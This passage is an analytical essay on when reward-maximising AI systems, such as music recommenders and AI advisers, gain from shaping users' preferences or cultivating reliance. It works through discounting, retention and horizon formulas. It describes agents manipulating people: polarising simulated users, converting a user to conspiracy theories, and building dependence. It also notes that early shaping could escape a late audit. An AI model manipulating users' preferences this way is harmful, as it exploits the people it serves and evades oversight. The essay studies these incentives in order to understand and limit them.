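# When it pays an AI agent to change a person's preferences: discounting, horizons and the cost of influence

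## What it means to invest in a person's preferences

Preference shaping means acting so that a person's preferences differ from what they would otherwise have been. An AI system that earns reward by satisfying a person can sometimes earn more by shaping their preferences first and satisfying them afterwards. The system usually gives up some reward at the start, because time spent building a new taste is not spent serving the old one, but reward is easier to earn later. Investments have the same structure, so the calculations people use to value them also apply to preference shaping.

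Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a music service that rewards its recommender for the number of songs people play. Fans of Band A listen fairly little, while fans of Band C listen more than anyone else on the platform. A new user likes Band A and has never played Band C. In the service's data, people who come to like Band B more also come to like Band C more. The recommender can therefore keep recommending Band A, or it can recommend Band B until the user develops a taste for Band C and gain the extra plays from then on.

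Suppose Band A brings 20 plays a week. A week of Band B brings only 10, but Band C then brings 21 a week. The detour through Band B loses 10 plays in the first week and gains 1 in each later week. It is a loss if only the first week counts, but over a full year it comes out 41 plays ahead, provided the new taste lasts.

The difference between 20 and 21 can have an innocent cause. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why one preference can earn a recommender more than another: the platform may have more content for it, or people with a strong taste may engage more than people with a mild one.

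### Agent, reward and preference state

These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The *agent* is the system that chooses, here the recommender. The *reward* is the number it receives after each choice, here 20 for a week of Band A. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected discounted return, which is the weighted sum of all future rewards. A policy can be optimal in this sense without being good for anybody.

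The *preference state* is the person's current preferences, treated as a variable that the agent's actions can change. If a score from 0 to 1 measures the user's taste for Band C, the week of Band B might raise the preference state from 0.1 to 0.8. A single number is a simplification. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also treats preferences as state variables, but divides them into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. Hunger can change momentary wants within an hour, while values tend to persist for years, so a cost or lifetime measured for one layer is a poor guide to another.

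The agent does not need an explicit model of a person's preferences to invest in them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses recommenders whose record of a person consists mostly of recent clicks, while the person's real interests stay hidden. It gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet an article on federal politics will probably do better with Alice. The paper therefore adds the hidden interests to its causal diagram, with one arrow into them from earlier recommendations and another from them to later clicks. An algorithm that sees only clicks can still learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later.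 In the paper's simulation, a standard learning algorithm learned this and polarised simulated users early on because polarised users were easier to serve afterwards.

### Patience and horizon

Whether the detour through Band B is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives next month's reward relative to this week's. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the weight on reward one period later. It lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k periods away has weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a play next week counts as 0.9 of a play now, and a play ten weeks away counts as about 0.35. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the current period's reward and is called *myopic*.

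Changing the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's decision even when every reward stays the same. In a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent takes the left branch of a fork when γ is below 0.5 and the right branch when it is above.

The *effective horizon* expresses γ as a length of time. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) defines it as 1/(1 − γ) periods, because a constant reward of 1 per period, discounted forever, is worth as much as that many periods of the same reward without discounting. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 periods, but about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth period, so it is not a cut-off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of periods needed to hold all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For this kind of discounting, that number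 is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. The last column below uses this measure with ε = 0.05.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight on reward 10 periods away | Periods holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 299 |

Some agents instead count rewards only over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, H. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks of this kind from tasks that go on indefinitely with discounting, and from tasks that count only the long-run average reward per period. With H = 5, the music recommender counts only five weeks of plays, so a detour that loses ten plays and recovers one a week cannot make up the loss.

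*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser whose messages can raise a person's reliance, meaning the fraction of behaviour that follows the advice. Oberman calls cultivating reliance an investment and shows that one extra round can make it worthwhile. In one example, the best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The paper leaves changes in what the person wants to future work, so its result applies to preferences only by analogy.

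Long horizons are also used in practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender tuned to keep people engaged and returning, using early signals as a proxy for retention. It reports that both engagement and retention improved in a long-running online test. Better recommendations for fixed tastes would also produce these gains, so they aren't evidence that anyone's tastes changed. But they do suggest that we shouldn't assume by default that commercial systems are myopic.

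### Real-time reward

A patient agent has a reason to shape a person's preferences only if its objective uses the changed preferences to score some of its actions. When a person's preferences change, the objective has to use the preferences from some point in time to score each action. *Real-time reward* uses the preferences the person has at that moment. Many recommenders have this objective though nobody chose it, because a click on Thursday reflects the person's preferences on Thursday. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in general.

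Write θ for the preference state and R(θ, a) for the reward that a person in state θ gives to action a. Over three periods, without discounting, real-time reward is

R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂).

The first action, a₀, enters this sum in two places. It earns a reward in the first term, and it helps to determine θ₁, the preferences used to evaluate the second action. Later actions are likewise evaluated under preferences that earlier actions helped to shape, so an agent that maximises the sum will give up reward in the first term whenever doing so adds more to the later terms.

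Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example in which an AI system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates the conspiracy material at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then rates the same material at +100. If the system keeps showing it to him, the total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

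Under *initial-preference reward*, which scores every step by θ₀, each exposure counts as −100 however Bob feels about it later, so the best policy is to leave him alone. But if Bob started out believing conspiracy theories, this objective would keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing it can even push a person away from the initial preferences it uses for scoring.

### Incentive, ability and side effect

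Discussions of manipulation often fail to distinguish between an agent that could change someone's preferences, one whose best policy is to do so, and one that does so as a side effect. Investment calculations concern only the second case, in which the agent has an *incentive* to change the person's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to change a person's preferences if every optimal policy makes those preferences evolve differently from how they would have if the agent had done nothing. The definition compares against inaction because people's preferences change anyway. Kanwal and Tran's list of causes includes ageing, bodily states and the act of choosing itself. A difference in someone's tastes before and after they interact with an agent is therefore not enough to show that the agent shaped them.

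*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition, under which an agent has an incentive to control something only if control is both useful and possible. In a causal diagram, this means that a path runs from the agent's decision, through the person's opinions, to the reward. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but not this one, an agent has an incentive to shift preferences if all its optimal policies happen to shift them, even if it earns nothing from the shift.

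Most of this disagreement disappears when changing the user's taste means losing plays at first. A week of Band B brings ten fewer plays than a week of Band A, so if the best policy still includes that week, it must be because of what the new taste brings in later. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a test for intended influence, due to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that leads to the same conclusion. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if it would be content with a different policy were the effect guaranteed to happen anyway. If the user were certain to develop a taste for Band C by herself, the recommender would do better to skip Band B and keep the ten plays, so it recommends Band B in order to change her taste.

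The agent must also be able to change the preference. In the recommender that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the opinions a user held before the first post would be useful to control, but no post can change them, so the recommender has no incentive to control them. A trained system may also fail to find a policy that would earn more reward by changing preferences. Sparr points out that when each recommendation moves a preference only slightly and noisily, training may favour immediate rewards over long-term planning. So a calculation can show that changing preferences would increase reward under the objective, but whether a particular system will do it depends on what it has learned.

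A *side effect* is a change in preferences that the agent causes without gaining from it. In the 2022 simulations of Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree, although it did not take future reward into account. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, design a training objective that removes the incentive to control preferences, but they warn that the resulting agent may still affect them systematically while pursuing something else. Their method is safe only where this undirected influence is unlikely to do harm, and they describe proving that condition as an open challenge. Similarly, a calculation showing that an agent has no reason to invest in changing a person's preferences does not rule out other causes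 of change, including influence that is rewarded in the same step that causes it, as with clickbait.

### Which changes are welcome

Changing what people want often helps them, as when a teacher or therapist does it. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desire back to Aristotle, and note that public health treats preferences for smoking and other drug use as legitimate targets for change. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main thing a tutoring assistant or therapy chatbot offers.

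The arithmetic is the same in these cases as in Bob's. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano practice, which a reluctant pupil rates at −100 on the first day and at +100 once she has come to enjoy it, none of the numbers change. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own example, too, a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The calculation can also come out against a change that the person would be glad of, as when an app that is rewarded for each session would lose reward by curing a patient.

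The cases seem to differ in how the change came about, which figures for cost and gain don't capture, so a moral judgement about shaping has to rest on something other than those figures. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral judgements shift between rounds of questions. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, such as those from deliberation, from "illegitimate" ones that a system might do better to ignore, and concludes that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism. Carroll and colleagues instead try a formal rule that accepts a policy only if every version of the person, changed or unchanged, rates it at least as highly as inaction. The rule protects Bob, but it would also forbid the piano lessons, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

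### The four quantities

Whether an objective makes shaping worthwhile depends on the answers to four questions, best taken in this order.

- What does it cost? The *influence cost*, c, is the reward the agent gives up, once, in order to shape. In the music case c = 10.
- What does it gain? The *gain*, g, is the extra reward in the first period after shaping, compared with not shaping. In the music case g = 1.
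- How long does it last? The *retention*, ρ, is the fraction of the preference change that survives each period. At ρ = 1 the change is permanent and the gain stays at 1 play a week. At ρ = 0.5 it falls to half a play in the second week and a quarter in the third.
- How does the agent weigh time? A discount factor γ, a horizon H or a long-run average can each supply the answer, and for a discounting agent the first three quantities fix a break-even value of γ above which shaping pays.

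## Compute the break-even discount factor from cost, gain and persistence

One act of shaping brings a loss followed by a series of gains. The music recommender, for example, loses 10 plays and then gains 1 extra play a week. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of loss an opportunity cost, which the agent has an incentive to accept only if the later increase in reward is larger. Discounting shrinks the later increase but not the initial loss, so the calculation must weight each period's gain separately.

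### The value of one act

Call the week of Band B period 0. The agent pays c in that period, at full weight. In period 1 it gains g, with weight γ. By period 2 only a fraction ρ of the change remains, so the gain is gρ, with weight γ². In period 3 the gain is gρ², with weight γ³, and so on. The value V of shaping, compared with leaving the person's preferences alone, is therefore

V = −c + γg + γ²gρ + γ³gρ² + …

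Each gain in this series is γρ times the one before it. A series that starts at γg and shrinks by a constant factor γρ adds up to γg/(1 − γρ), so

V = −c + γg/(1 − γρ).

With a permanent taste (ρ = 1) and γ = 0.9, the extra plays are worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 plays today. The week of Band B loses 10 plays, so the recommender does better by staying with Band A. At γ = 0.95, the same extra plays are worth 19, and the week of Band B yields a net gain of 9 plays.

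V rises steadily with γ, so there is a single crossing point. Setting V to zero gives γg = c(1 − γρ), and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ* = c/(g + cρ).

This is the break-even discount factor, and an agent does better by shaping the preference only if its γ is higher. In the music case with a permanent taste, γ* is 10/11, or about 0.909. When the system converts Bob to conspiracy theories, it gives up 100 in the first step and gains 100 in every later one, so γ* is 100/200 = 0.5, provided the system keeps showing him the material indefinitely.

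If the change disappears after one period of gain, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to c/g. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test of this case for learning algorithms. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now (c = 0.5) and raises it by one point in the next round (g = 1), with no effect after that. The formula gives γ* = 0.5, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the agent gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one.

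### Retention and the break-even point

The formula is easier to read if we replace the discount factor with an interest rate. Suppose reward one period later is worth 1/(1 + i) of reward now, where i is the interest rate per period. Substituting this for γ turns the gain term into g/(1 + i − ρ), which equals c when

i = g/c − (1 − ρ).

The rate of return on shaping is the gain per unit of cost minus the decay rate. Economists value machines in the same way. Keynes's "marginal efficiency of capital" is the interest rate at which a machine's discounted earnings equal its price, and it is lower for machines that wear out faster.

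In the music case, g/c is 1/10, so a permanent change returns 10 per cent a week. If the taste loses 5 per cent of its strength each week, the return falls to 5 per cent, and γ* is 1/1.05, or 0.952. The table gives γ* for five levels of retention. The half-life, log_ρ(0.5), is the time the change takes to lose half its strength.

| Retention ρ | Half-life in weeks | Total extra plays without discounting, g/(1 − ρ) | Return per week | Break-even γ* | Effective horizon at γ*, in weeks |
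|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | unlimited | 10% | 0.909 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 9% | 0.917 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 5% | 0.952 | 21 |
| 0.92 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 2% | 0.980 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0% | never pays | – |

Small differences in retention matter most near the bottom of the table. Lowering retention (ρ) from 0.92 to 0.9 shortens the half-life by less than two weeks, but it raises the break-even discount factor from 0.980 to 1. At ρ = 0.9, the extra plays add up to exactly 10 without discounting, so an agent with γ below 1 values them at less than the 10 plays it gave up.

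The same limit applies to any cost and gain. γ* is below 1 only if c is less than g + cρ, which rearranges to

g/(1 − ρ) > c.

The left side is the total gain without discounting. If it doesn't exceed the cost, no discount factor below 1 makes shaping worthwhile. This check requires only the cost, the gain and how quickly the influence fades, so it can rule out the investment for every discounting agent.

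### Why decay acts like extra impatience

A gain ten weeks away counts for little with an impatient agent, and it counts for little with any agent if the new taste has mostly faded by then. The two effects multiply. With γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.95, each week's gain is worth 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the previous week's, which is how an agent with a discount factor of 0.9025 would value the gains from a permanent change. (The match is exact if the permanent gain is g/ρ instead of g, because the first week's gain has not yet decayed.)

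The discount factor γ and the retention rate ρ can both be read as survival probabilities. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ as the probability that the agent's task continues for another step. On this reading, the agent cares less about week ten because the task may have ended by then. The corresponding hazard rate, the constant risk of ending per unit of time, is −ln γ. Similarly, a taste that fades by 5 per cent a week produces the same expected number of plays as one that stays at full strength but has a 5 per cent chance of vanishing each week. The agent collects a later gain only if both the task and the taste have survived, so the two hazard rates add. At γ = ρ = 0.95, each is about 0.051 and their sum is about 0.103.

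But decay only lowers the value of changing the person's preferences, while impatience affects everything the agent does. A designer who lowers γ to stop a recommender from shaping tastes also makes it less willing to introduce a user to an album that takes a few listens to enjoy. If the user's tastes revert quickly instead, the recommender loses the incentive to shape them but stays just as patient about other things.

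### The discount factor to compare it with

Whether an agent shapes a person's preferences depends on the agent's own discount factor, γ, which someone has to choose. Economists treat a person's discount factor as part of what the person wants. In reinforcement learning, as Rawat explains, it is often a tuning parameter. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes a standard method of estimating values converge, so a designer can have good reasons unrelated to influence for choosing 0.99 over 0.9. In the music case with a permanent taste, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the result of the detour from a loss of 1 play to a gain of 89.

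*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender at Spotify and compares it with earlier systems that planned less far ahead, including a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 and a product recommender with one of 0.9. At 0.4, even a permanent change is worthwhile only if the gain in each later period is more than one and a half times the cost. At 0.9, the gain has to be more than a ninth of the cost, and in the music case it falls just short of that.

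The formula only works if cost, gain, retention and discount factor all refer to the same period. The two discount factors above apply to a single recommendation, while the music case counts in weeks. A factor of 0.9 per recommendation becomes about 0.48 over seven recommendations, so a recommender that makes one a day discounts future rewards much more heavily than one with γ = 0.9 per week. The threshold of 0.909 per week corresponds to about 0.986 per day.

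The configured γ may also differ from the discounting that training effectively applies. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 in their test, well below the break-even value of 0.5, and their baseline algorithm almost never learned to cooperate. They then added an outer training loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing agents with copies of the best. Agents in large populations then often cooperated, although γ was still 0. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was partly selecting for results over a longer period than the individual agents took into account. Someone who compares γ* with the configured γ of a system trained this way could wrongly conclude that the system has nothing to gain from shaping.

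### Doubling the cost or the gain

Gain and cost affect the rate of return only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves γ* unchanged. Doubling the cost of the detour to 20 plays halves the return on a permanent change to 5 per cent a week and raises γ* from 0.909 to 0.952. Doubling the gain to 2 plays a week instead raises the return to 20 per cent and lowers γ* to 0.833.

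When the taste fades, the same changes have larger effects. At ρ = 0.95 the extra plays add up to 20 before discounting, so at a cost of 20 shaping doesn't pay for any agent that discounts. Doubling the gain instead, at the same retention, lowers γ* from 0.952 to 0.870. At ρ = 0.9, where shaping never paid before, doubling the gain brings γ* down to 0.909.

### Delay and failure

A new taste may take time to show up in what a person does. If the extra plays begin d weeks later than in the basic case, each of them has its weight multiplied by γᵈ, and the value becomes

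V = −c + γᵈ × γg/(1 − γρ).

γ* no longer has a simple expression, but a computer can find it by trying values until V is zero. With a permanent taste, a delay of four weeks raises γ* from 0.909 to 0.930, and a delay of ten weeks raises it to 0.946. If shaping was profitable for some agents without a delay, it is still profitable for some with one, because γᵈ approaches 1 as γ does. This assumes the taste doesn't start to fade before it appears.

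An attempt to shape can also fail. If it succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one but leaves the person's preferences where they were, the expected gain is pg and

γ* = c/(pg + cρ).

An even chance of failure has the same effect as doubling the cost. It raises γ* to 0.952 for a permanent taste. At ρ = 0.95, it removes the incentive to shape the user's taste however patient the agent is, which a delay cannot do. If an attempt could also backfire and leave the user tired of both bands, the expected gain would be smaller still.

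### When the person may leave

A recommender earns nothing from a person's tastes once that person cancels the subscription or deletes the app. Maystre, Russo and Zhao model this by giving each user the same chance of leaving on any given day. They show that the expected total reward until the user leaves equals a discounted sum over an endless future, with the daily chance of staying as the discount factor. So a system that adds up each user's lifetime listening discounts the future, even without an explicit discount factor.

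If the agent also has a discount factor of its own, the two multiply. Write s for the chance that the person stays for another period. Replacing γ with γs throughout gives

V = −c + γsg/(1 − γsρ),

and the agent's own discount factor now has to exceed γ*/s. If s is no higher than γ*, shaping never pays. Take a permanent taste and a user who stays from one week to the next with probability 0.9. She can be expected to stay for another nine weeks after the week of Band B, which brings back 9 of the 10 plays, so even a recommender that doesn't discount at all would lose by the detour.

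The table shows how each change moves the break-even point in the music case.

| Change to the music case | γ* with a permanent taste (ρ = 1) | γ* with a fading taste (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| Cost doubles | 0.952 | never pays |
| Gain doubles | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| Extra plays start 4 weeks late | 0.930 | 0.965 |
| Extra plays start 10 weeks late | 0.946 | 0.974 |
| Half of attempts fail | 0.952 | never pays |
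| 2% chance of leaving each week | 0.928 | 0.972 |
| 5% chance of leaving each week | 0.957 | never pays |

The chance that a user stays often depends on the person and on what the system recommends. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) models users of different types who leave when they dislike a recommendation. It uses the highest probability of staying as an ordinary discount factor and divides all the staying probabilities by that factor. The discount factor then accounts for the risk of leaving that is common to all users and recommendations, while the rescaled probabilities preserve the differences between them.

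Those differences matter for shaping, because a week of less welcome music could itself drive the user away. Maystre and colleagues assume in their model that leaving doesn't depend on what the app does, and the adjustment by s makes the same assumption. Suppose instead that the week of Band B adds its own risk of losing the user, that her new taste is permanent, and that the combined discount factor is 0.95. If she is certain to stay through that week, the detour is worth 9 plays. But her later listening, at 21 plays a week, is worth 399 plays in total, so an extra risk of about 2.3 per cent that she quits would cancel the gain. The basic formula omits this risk because it includes only the difference of 1 play between the two tastes, not the 20 plays that the recommender would get anyway. Where shaping annoys people, the risk of losing them may reduce the total reward by more than the amount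 given up in the first week.

### The same formula for reliance on advice

Oberman obtains the same threshold for an AI adviser that builds reliance. In each round the adviser either gives the most helpful answer or sends a message that is slightly less useful but makes the person more dependent on it. The second kind of message costs c in immediate approval. From a starting point of no reliance, it raises reliance by η, and each unit of reliance adds α to the approval the adviser receives in a round. Reliance fades at a rate δ per round. The break-even discount factor is

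γ* = c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

Substituting g for αη and ρ for 1 − δ gives the formula for preferences. One of Oberman's examples has a cost of 0.1, a gain of 0.01 per round and no decay. The cost and gain are each one hundredth of those in the music case, so γ* is again 0.909. In another example, the messages build reliance ten times as fast, which makes the gain equal to the cost and lowers γ* to 0.5. The adviser therefore gives plain answers at γ = 0.45 and cultivates reliance at γ = 0.55.

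Unlike the constant g in the formula, Oberman's gain shrinks as reliance grows. If a person already follows half of the advice, the next message brings half the gain, because only half as much reliance is left to add. Without decay, this raises the break-even discount factor from 0.909 to 0.952. The formula therefore applies to the first message, and Oberman's full theorem covers repeated ones.

The agreement between the two formulas is a check on the algebra, not evidence that people's preferences or habits behave like this. Both models assume that a change fades by a fixed fraction each period and that the reward rises in proportion to the change. Oberman calls his equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature", chosen because it is simple enough to prove things about.

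### What the formula assumes

The formula describes a single act of shaping whose cost falls in one period, but Carroll and colleagues note that influence often takes several steps. If the cost is spread over several periods, c can stand for the discounted sum of the losses. For example, if two weeks of Band B lose 5 plays each, c = 5 + 5γ. Repeated shaping is harder to include because an agent that can renew a fading taste has more options than shaping once or never.

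The gain must also be proportional to the change in preferences, so that halving the change halves the gain. People don't always respond this gradually. Suppose the user plays the extra songs only while at least 60 per cent of her new taste for Band C remains, then stops. At ρ = 0.95 she passes that point after ten weeks. By then the recommender has gained 10 extra plays, which only equal the cost even without discounting, so the detour never pays. The basic formula gives a γ* of 0.952 for the same rate of fading because it also counts small gains in later weeks, after she has stopped playing the extra songs.

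Finally, the formula assumes that the person doesn't react to being shaped. In Oberman's model, reliance grows with the adviser's efforts to build it, regardless of whether the advice is good. The simulated news readers of Krueger and colleagues do react. Each type of reader becomes more or less likely to use the service depending on how much the top article interests them. A music listener who noticed the shaping might skip the recommendations, which raises c, or deliberately go back to her old favourites, which lowers ρ. If her reaction is predictable, the new values can go into the formula. If it depends on what the recommender does next, c, g and ρ are no longer fixed, and the problem becomes a game between her and the recommender.

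## Adapt the calculation to a finite horizon or a long-run average

Some agents have no discount factor to compare with γ*. A designer might score a music recommender on total plays during a 12-week trial, or on average plays per week over the long run. Cost, gain and retention mean the same as before, but the agent adds them up differently.

### The payback horizon

Suppose the agent counts H periods at equal weight and shapes in the first of them. It pays c in that period and collects gains in the other H − 1, so

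V = −c + g + gρ + … + gρᴴ⁻² = −c + g(1 − ρᴴ⁻¹)/(1 − ρ).

If the change is permanent, the gains simply add up to (H − 1)g, and V is zero at

H* = 1 + c/g.

If it fades, setting V to zero gives ρᴴ⁻¹ = 1 − c(1 − ρ)/g, and taking logarithms gives

H* = 1 + ln(1 − c(1 − ρ)/g)/ln ρ.

This is the *payback horizon*, the number of periods that must count for the agent to recover what it gives up by shaping the preference. In the music case with a permanent taste, the recommender recovers its 10 plays at exactly 11 weeks and comes out ahead from 12 weeks on. At ρ = 0.95 the formula gives 14.5, so the recommender needs 15 whole weeks, and at ρ = 0.92 it needs 21. At ρ = 0.9 the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so no horizon is long enough. An undiscounted agent, like a discounting one, therefore benefits from shaping only if the total gain, g/(1 − ρ), exceeds c.

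For Bob's conversion the payback horizon is 2, the step at which his running total returned to zero.

With a permanent change, H* equals the effective horizon at γ*, which is also 11 weeks in the music case. The two differ when the taste fades. At ρ = 0.95, an undiscounted agent needs 15 weeks, but a discounting agent needs an effective horizon of 21 weeks. The discounting agent gives less weight to the early gains. If the taste is permanent, gains beyond the effective horizon make up for this, but a fading taste produces little gain that late. Converting γ to weeks and comparing the result with H* can therefore mislead. At ρ = 0.95, a recommender with γ = 0.94 would lose by the detour, even though its effective horizon of nearly 17 weeks is longer than H*.

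### Why shaping comes early

An agent that shapes a preference partway through the horizon has fewer periods left to recover what it gave up. Suppose the recommender counts plays over a 52-week year. If it builds a permanent taste in week 41, it gains 11 plays by the end of the year, 1 more than it needs to break even. In week 42 it would break even, and from week 43 on it would lose plays overall. The last week that gives a net gain is week 38 at ρ = 0.95 and week 32 at ρ = 0.92.

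The best action in a finite-horizon problem generally depends on how much time remains. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. Shaping, by contrast, makes sense only while enough time remains. An auditor who watched the recommender only for the last ten weeks of the year would therefore see no shaping, even if it had shaped preferences in January.

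How much the agent loses by waiting depends on retention. With a permanent taste, it loses 1 play for each week of delay. At ρ = 0.95, delaying the detour from week 1 to week 2 loses only the extra plays of the final week, when the taste would have faded to 8 per cent of its strength. Waiting until week 20 lowers the profit only from 8.5 plays to 6.1. So a deadline makes late shaping unprofitable in both cases, but gives the agent a strong reason to hurry only if the change lasts.

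The end effect applies only when the horizon has a fixed end. An agent that replans each week over the next 12 weeks always has 12 weeks ahead of it. If the taste is permanent, the agent calculates each week that the detour would gain 1 play if it started now and nothing if it waited a week, so it starts now.

### Discounting within a finite horizon

An agent can have both a discount factor and a last period. Each gain is then γρ times the one before it, and the series stops after H − 1 terms:

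V = −c + γg(1 − (γρ)ᴴ⁻¹)/(1 − γρ),

which is zero at

H* = 1 + ln(1 − c(1 − γρ)/(γg))/ln(γρ).

The logarithm exists only if γ is above the break-even value γ*, so shaping is worthwhile only if the agent is patient enough and has enough time. The table gives the fewest whole weeks the music recommender needs to recover its 10 plays.

| Discount factor γ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
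| 1 (no discounting) | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.98 | 13 | 19 | never |
| 0.95 | 16 | never | never |

Oberman works out a case of this kind for the AI adviser with a cost of 0.1, a gain of 0.01 and no decay, this time at γ = 0.95. A memory reset returns reliance to zero before each new session, so nothing carries over. The formula gives

H* = 1 + ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.05/(0.95 × 0.01))/ln 0.95 ≈ 15.6.

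In a 15-round session, a message in the first round can produce gains in the 14 later rounds. The discounted gains total 0.0973, slightly less than the cost. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.1020, which exceeds the cost, so the best policy builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones. The ratio of cost to gain is the same as in the music case, so 16 also appears in the bottom row of the table.

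The calculation covers only the first message, but Oberman proves that it determines whether any reliance-building message in the session is worth sending. A later message leaves the agent fewer rounds to benefit from the added reliance, and it adds less if earlier messages have already built some. So if a message in the first round is not worth sending, deleting the last reliance-building message from any plan makes the plan no worse, and repeating the deletion removes them all. Oberman also checked the result by directly computing the best policy for each session length.

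In a 16-round session, the best policy builds reliance exactly once, because a message in the second round would have only 14 rounds left, too few to make it worthwhile. The person ends the session following 1 per cent of the advice. A session just long enough to make influence worthwhile may therefore produce very little of it.

### Average reward

*Average reward* is the total reward over n periods divided by n, as n grows without limit. Dewanto and Gallagher trace its use to Howard in 1960, who needed a way to compare policies whose undiscounted totals are infinite. (They call this average the "gain", which is not the g used here.)

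A recommender that stays with Band A averages 20 plays a week. If it takes the detour and the new taste is permanent, it earns 10 plays in the first week and 21 in each later week, so its average after n weeks is

(10 + 21(n − 1))/n = 21 − 11/n.

After a year this average is 20.79, and in the limit it is 21. The detour raises the long-run average by the full gain of 1 play, because the plays lost along the way have no effect on the limit. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) makes the general point that rewards earned in any finite period don't affect the average return. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.) A permanent change is therefore worthwhile under this criterion however large the loss, provided it is finite. If the taste took 1,000 weeks of Band B to develop, the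 recommender would need 11,000 weeks, more than two centuries, to break even, and the detour would still give the higher long-run average. Carroll and colleagues state their theorem about sufficiently long horizons in terms of this average.

This result depends on the user never leaving. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if a task eventually ends and earns nothing afterwards, the long-run average is zero for every policy. If all of a music service's users eventually cancel, the service can't rank its policies by long-run average reward per user unless it stops averaging when each user cancels.

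### Keeping up a fading taste

If the taste fades, a single detour has no effect on the long-run average. At ρ = 0.95 the extra plays never total more than 20, and 20 divided by an ever larger number of weeks approaches zero, so the average is 20 plays a week with or without the detour. Average reward also doesn't penalise a detour that loses more plays than it gains. At ρ = 0.8 the detour loses 10 plays and recovers only 5, but both policies still average 20 plays a week.

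To raise the average, the agent has to keep renewing the taste. Suppose the recommender plays Band B every n weeks, and each time this costs 10 plays and restores the taste to full strength. One cycle then consists of a week that loses c followed by n − 1 weeks of fading gains, which is the finite-horizon sum with n in place of H. The average change per week is

(−c + g(1 − ρⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − ρ))/n.

Renewal pays if the cycle is longer than the payback horizon. At ρ = 0.95, renewing the taste once a year gains about 8.5 plays a year, while renewing it every 10 weeks loses 2.6 plays per cycle, because the recommender keeps paying for a taste that it hasn't finished using. Some cycle is long enough exactly when

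g/(1 − ρ) > c.

At ρ = 0.9 the two sides are equal, so no schedule of upkeep produces a net gain. The condition would be the same if repeated acts added to one another instead of restoring a fixed maximum, because each act would still cost c and bring in g/(1 − ρ) before its effect faded. Both versions assume that a renewal costs as much as the first detour. Reviving interest in a half-remembered band may be easier than introducing a new one, so upkeep could be worthwhile at a lower retention.

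### The limit of patience

Average reward is what discounted reward turns into as γ approaches 1. The discounted total itself may grow without limit, but (1 − γ) times the total approaches the average, as Dewanto and Gallagher show. For a permanent change, the value of shaping is

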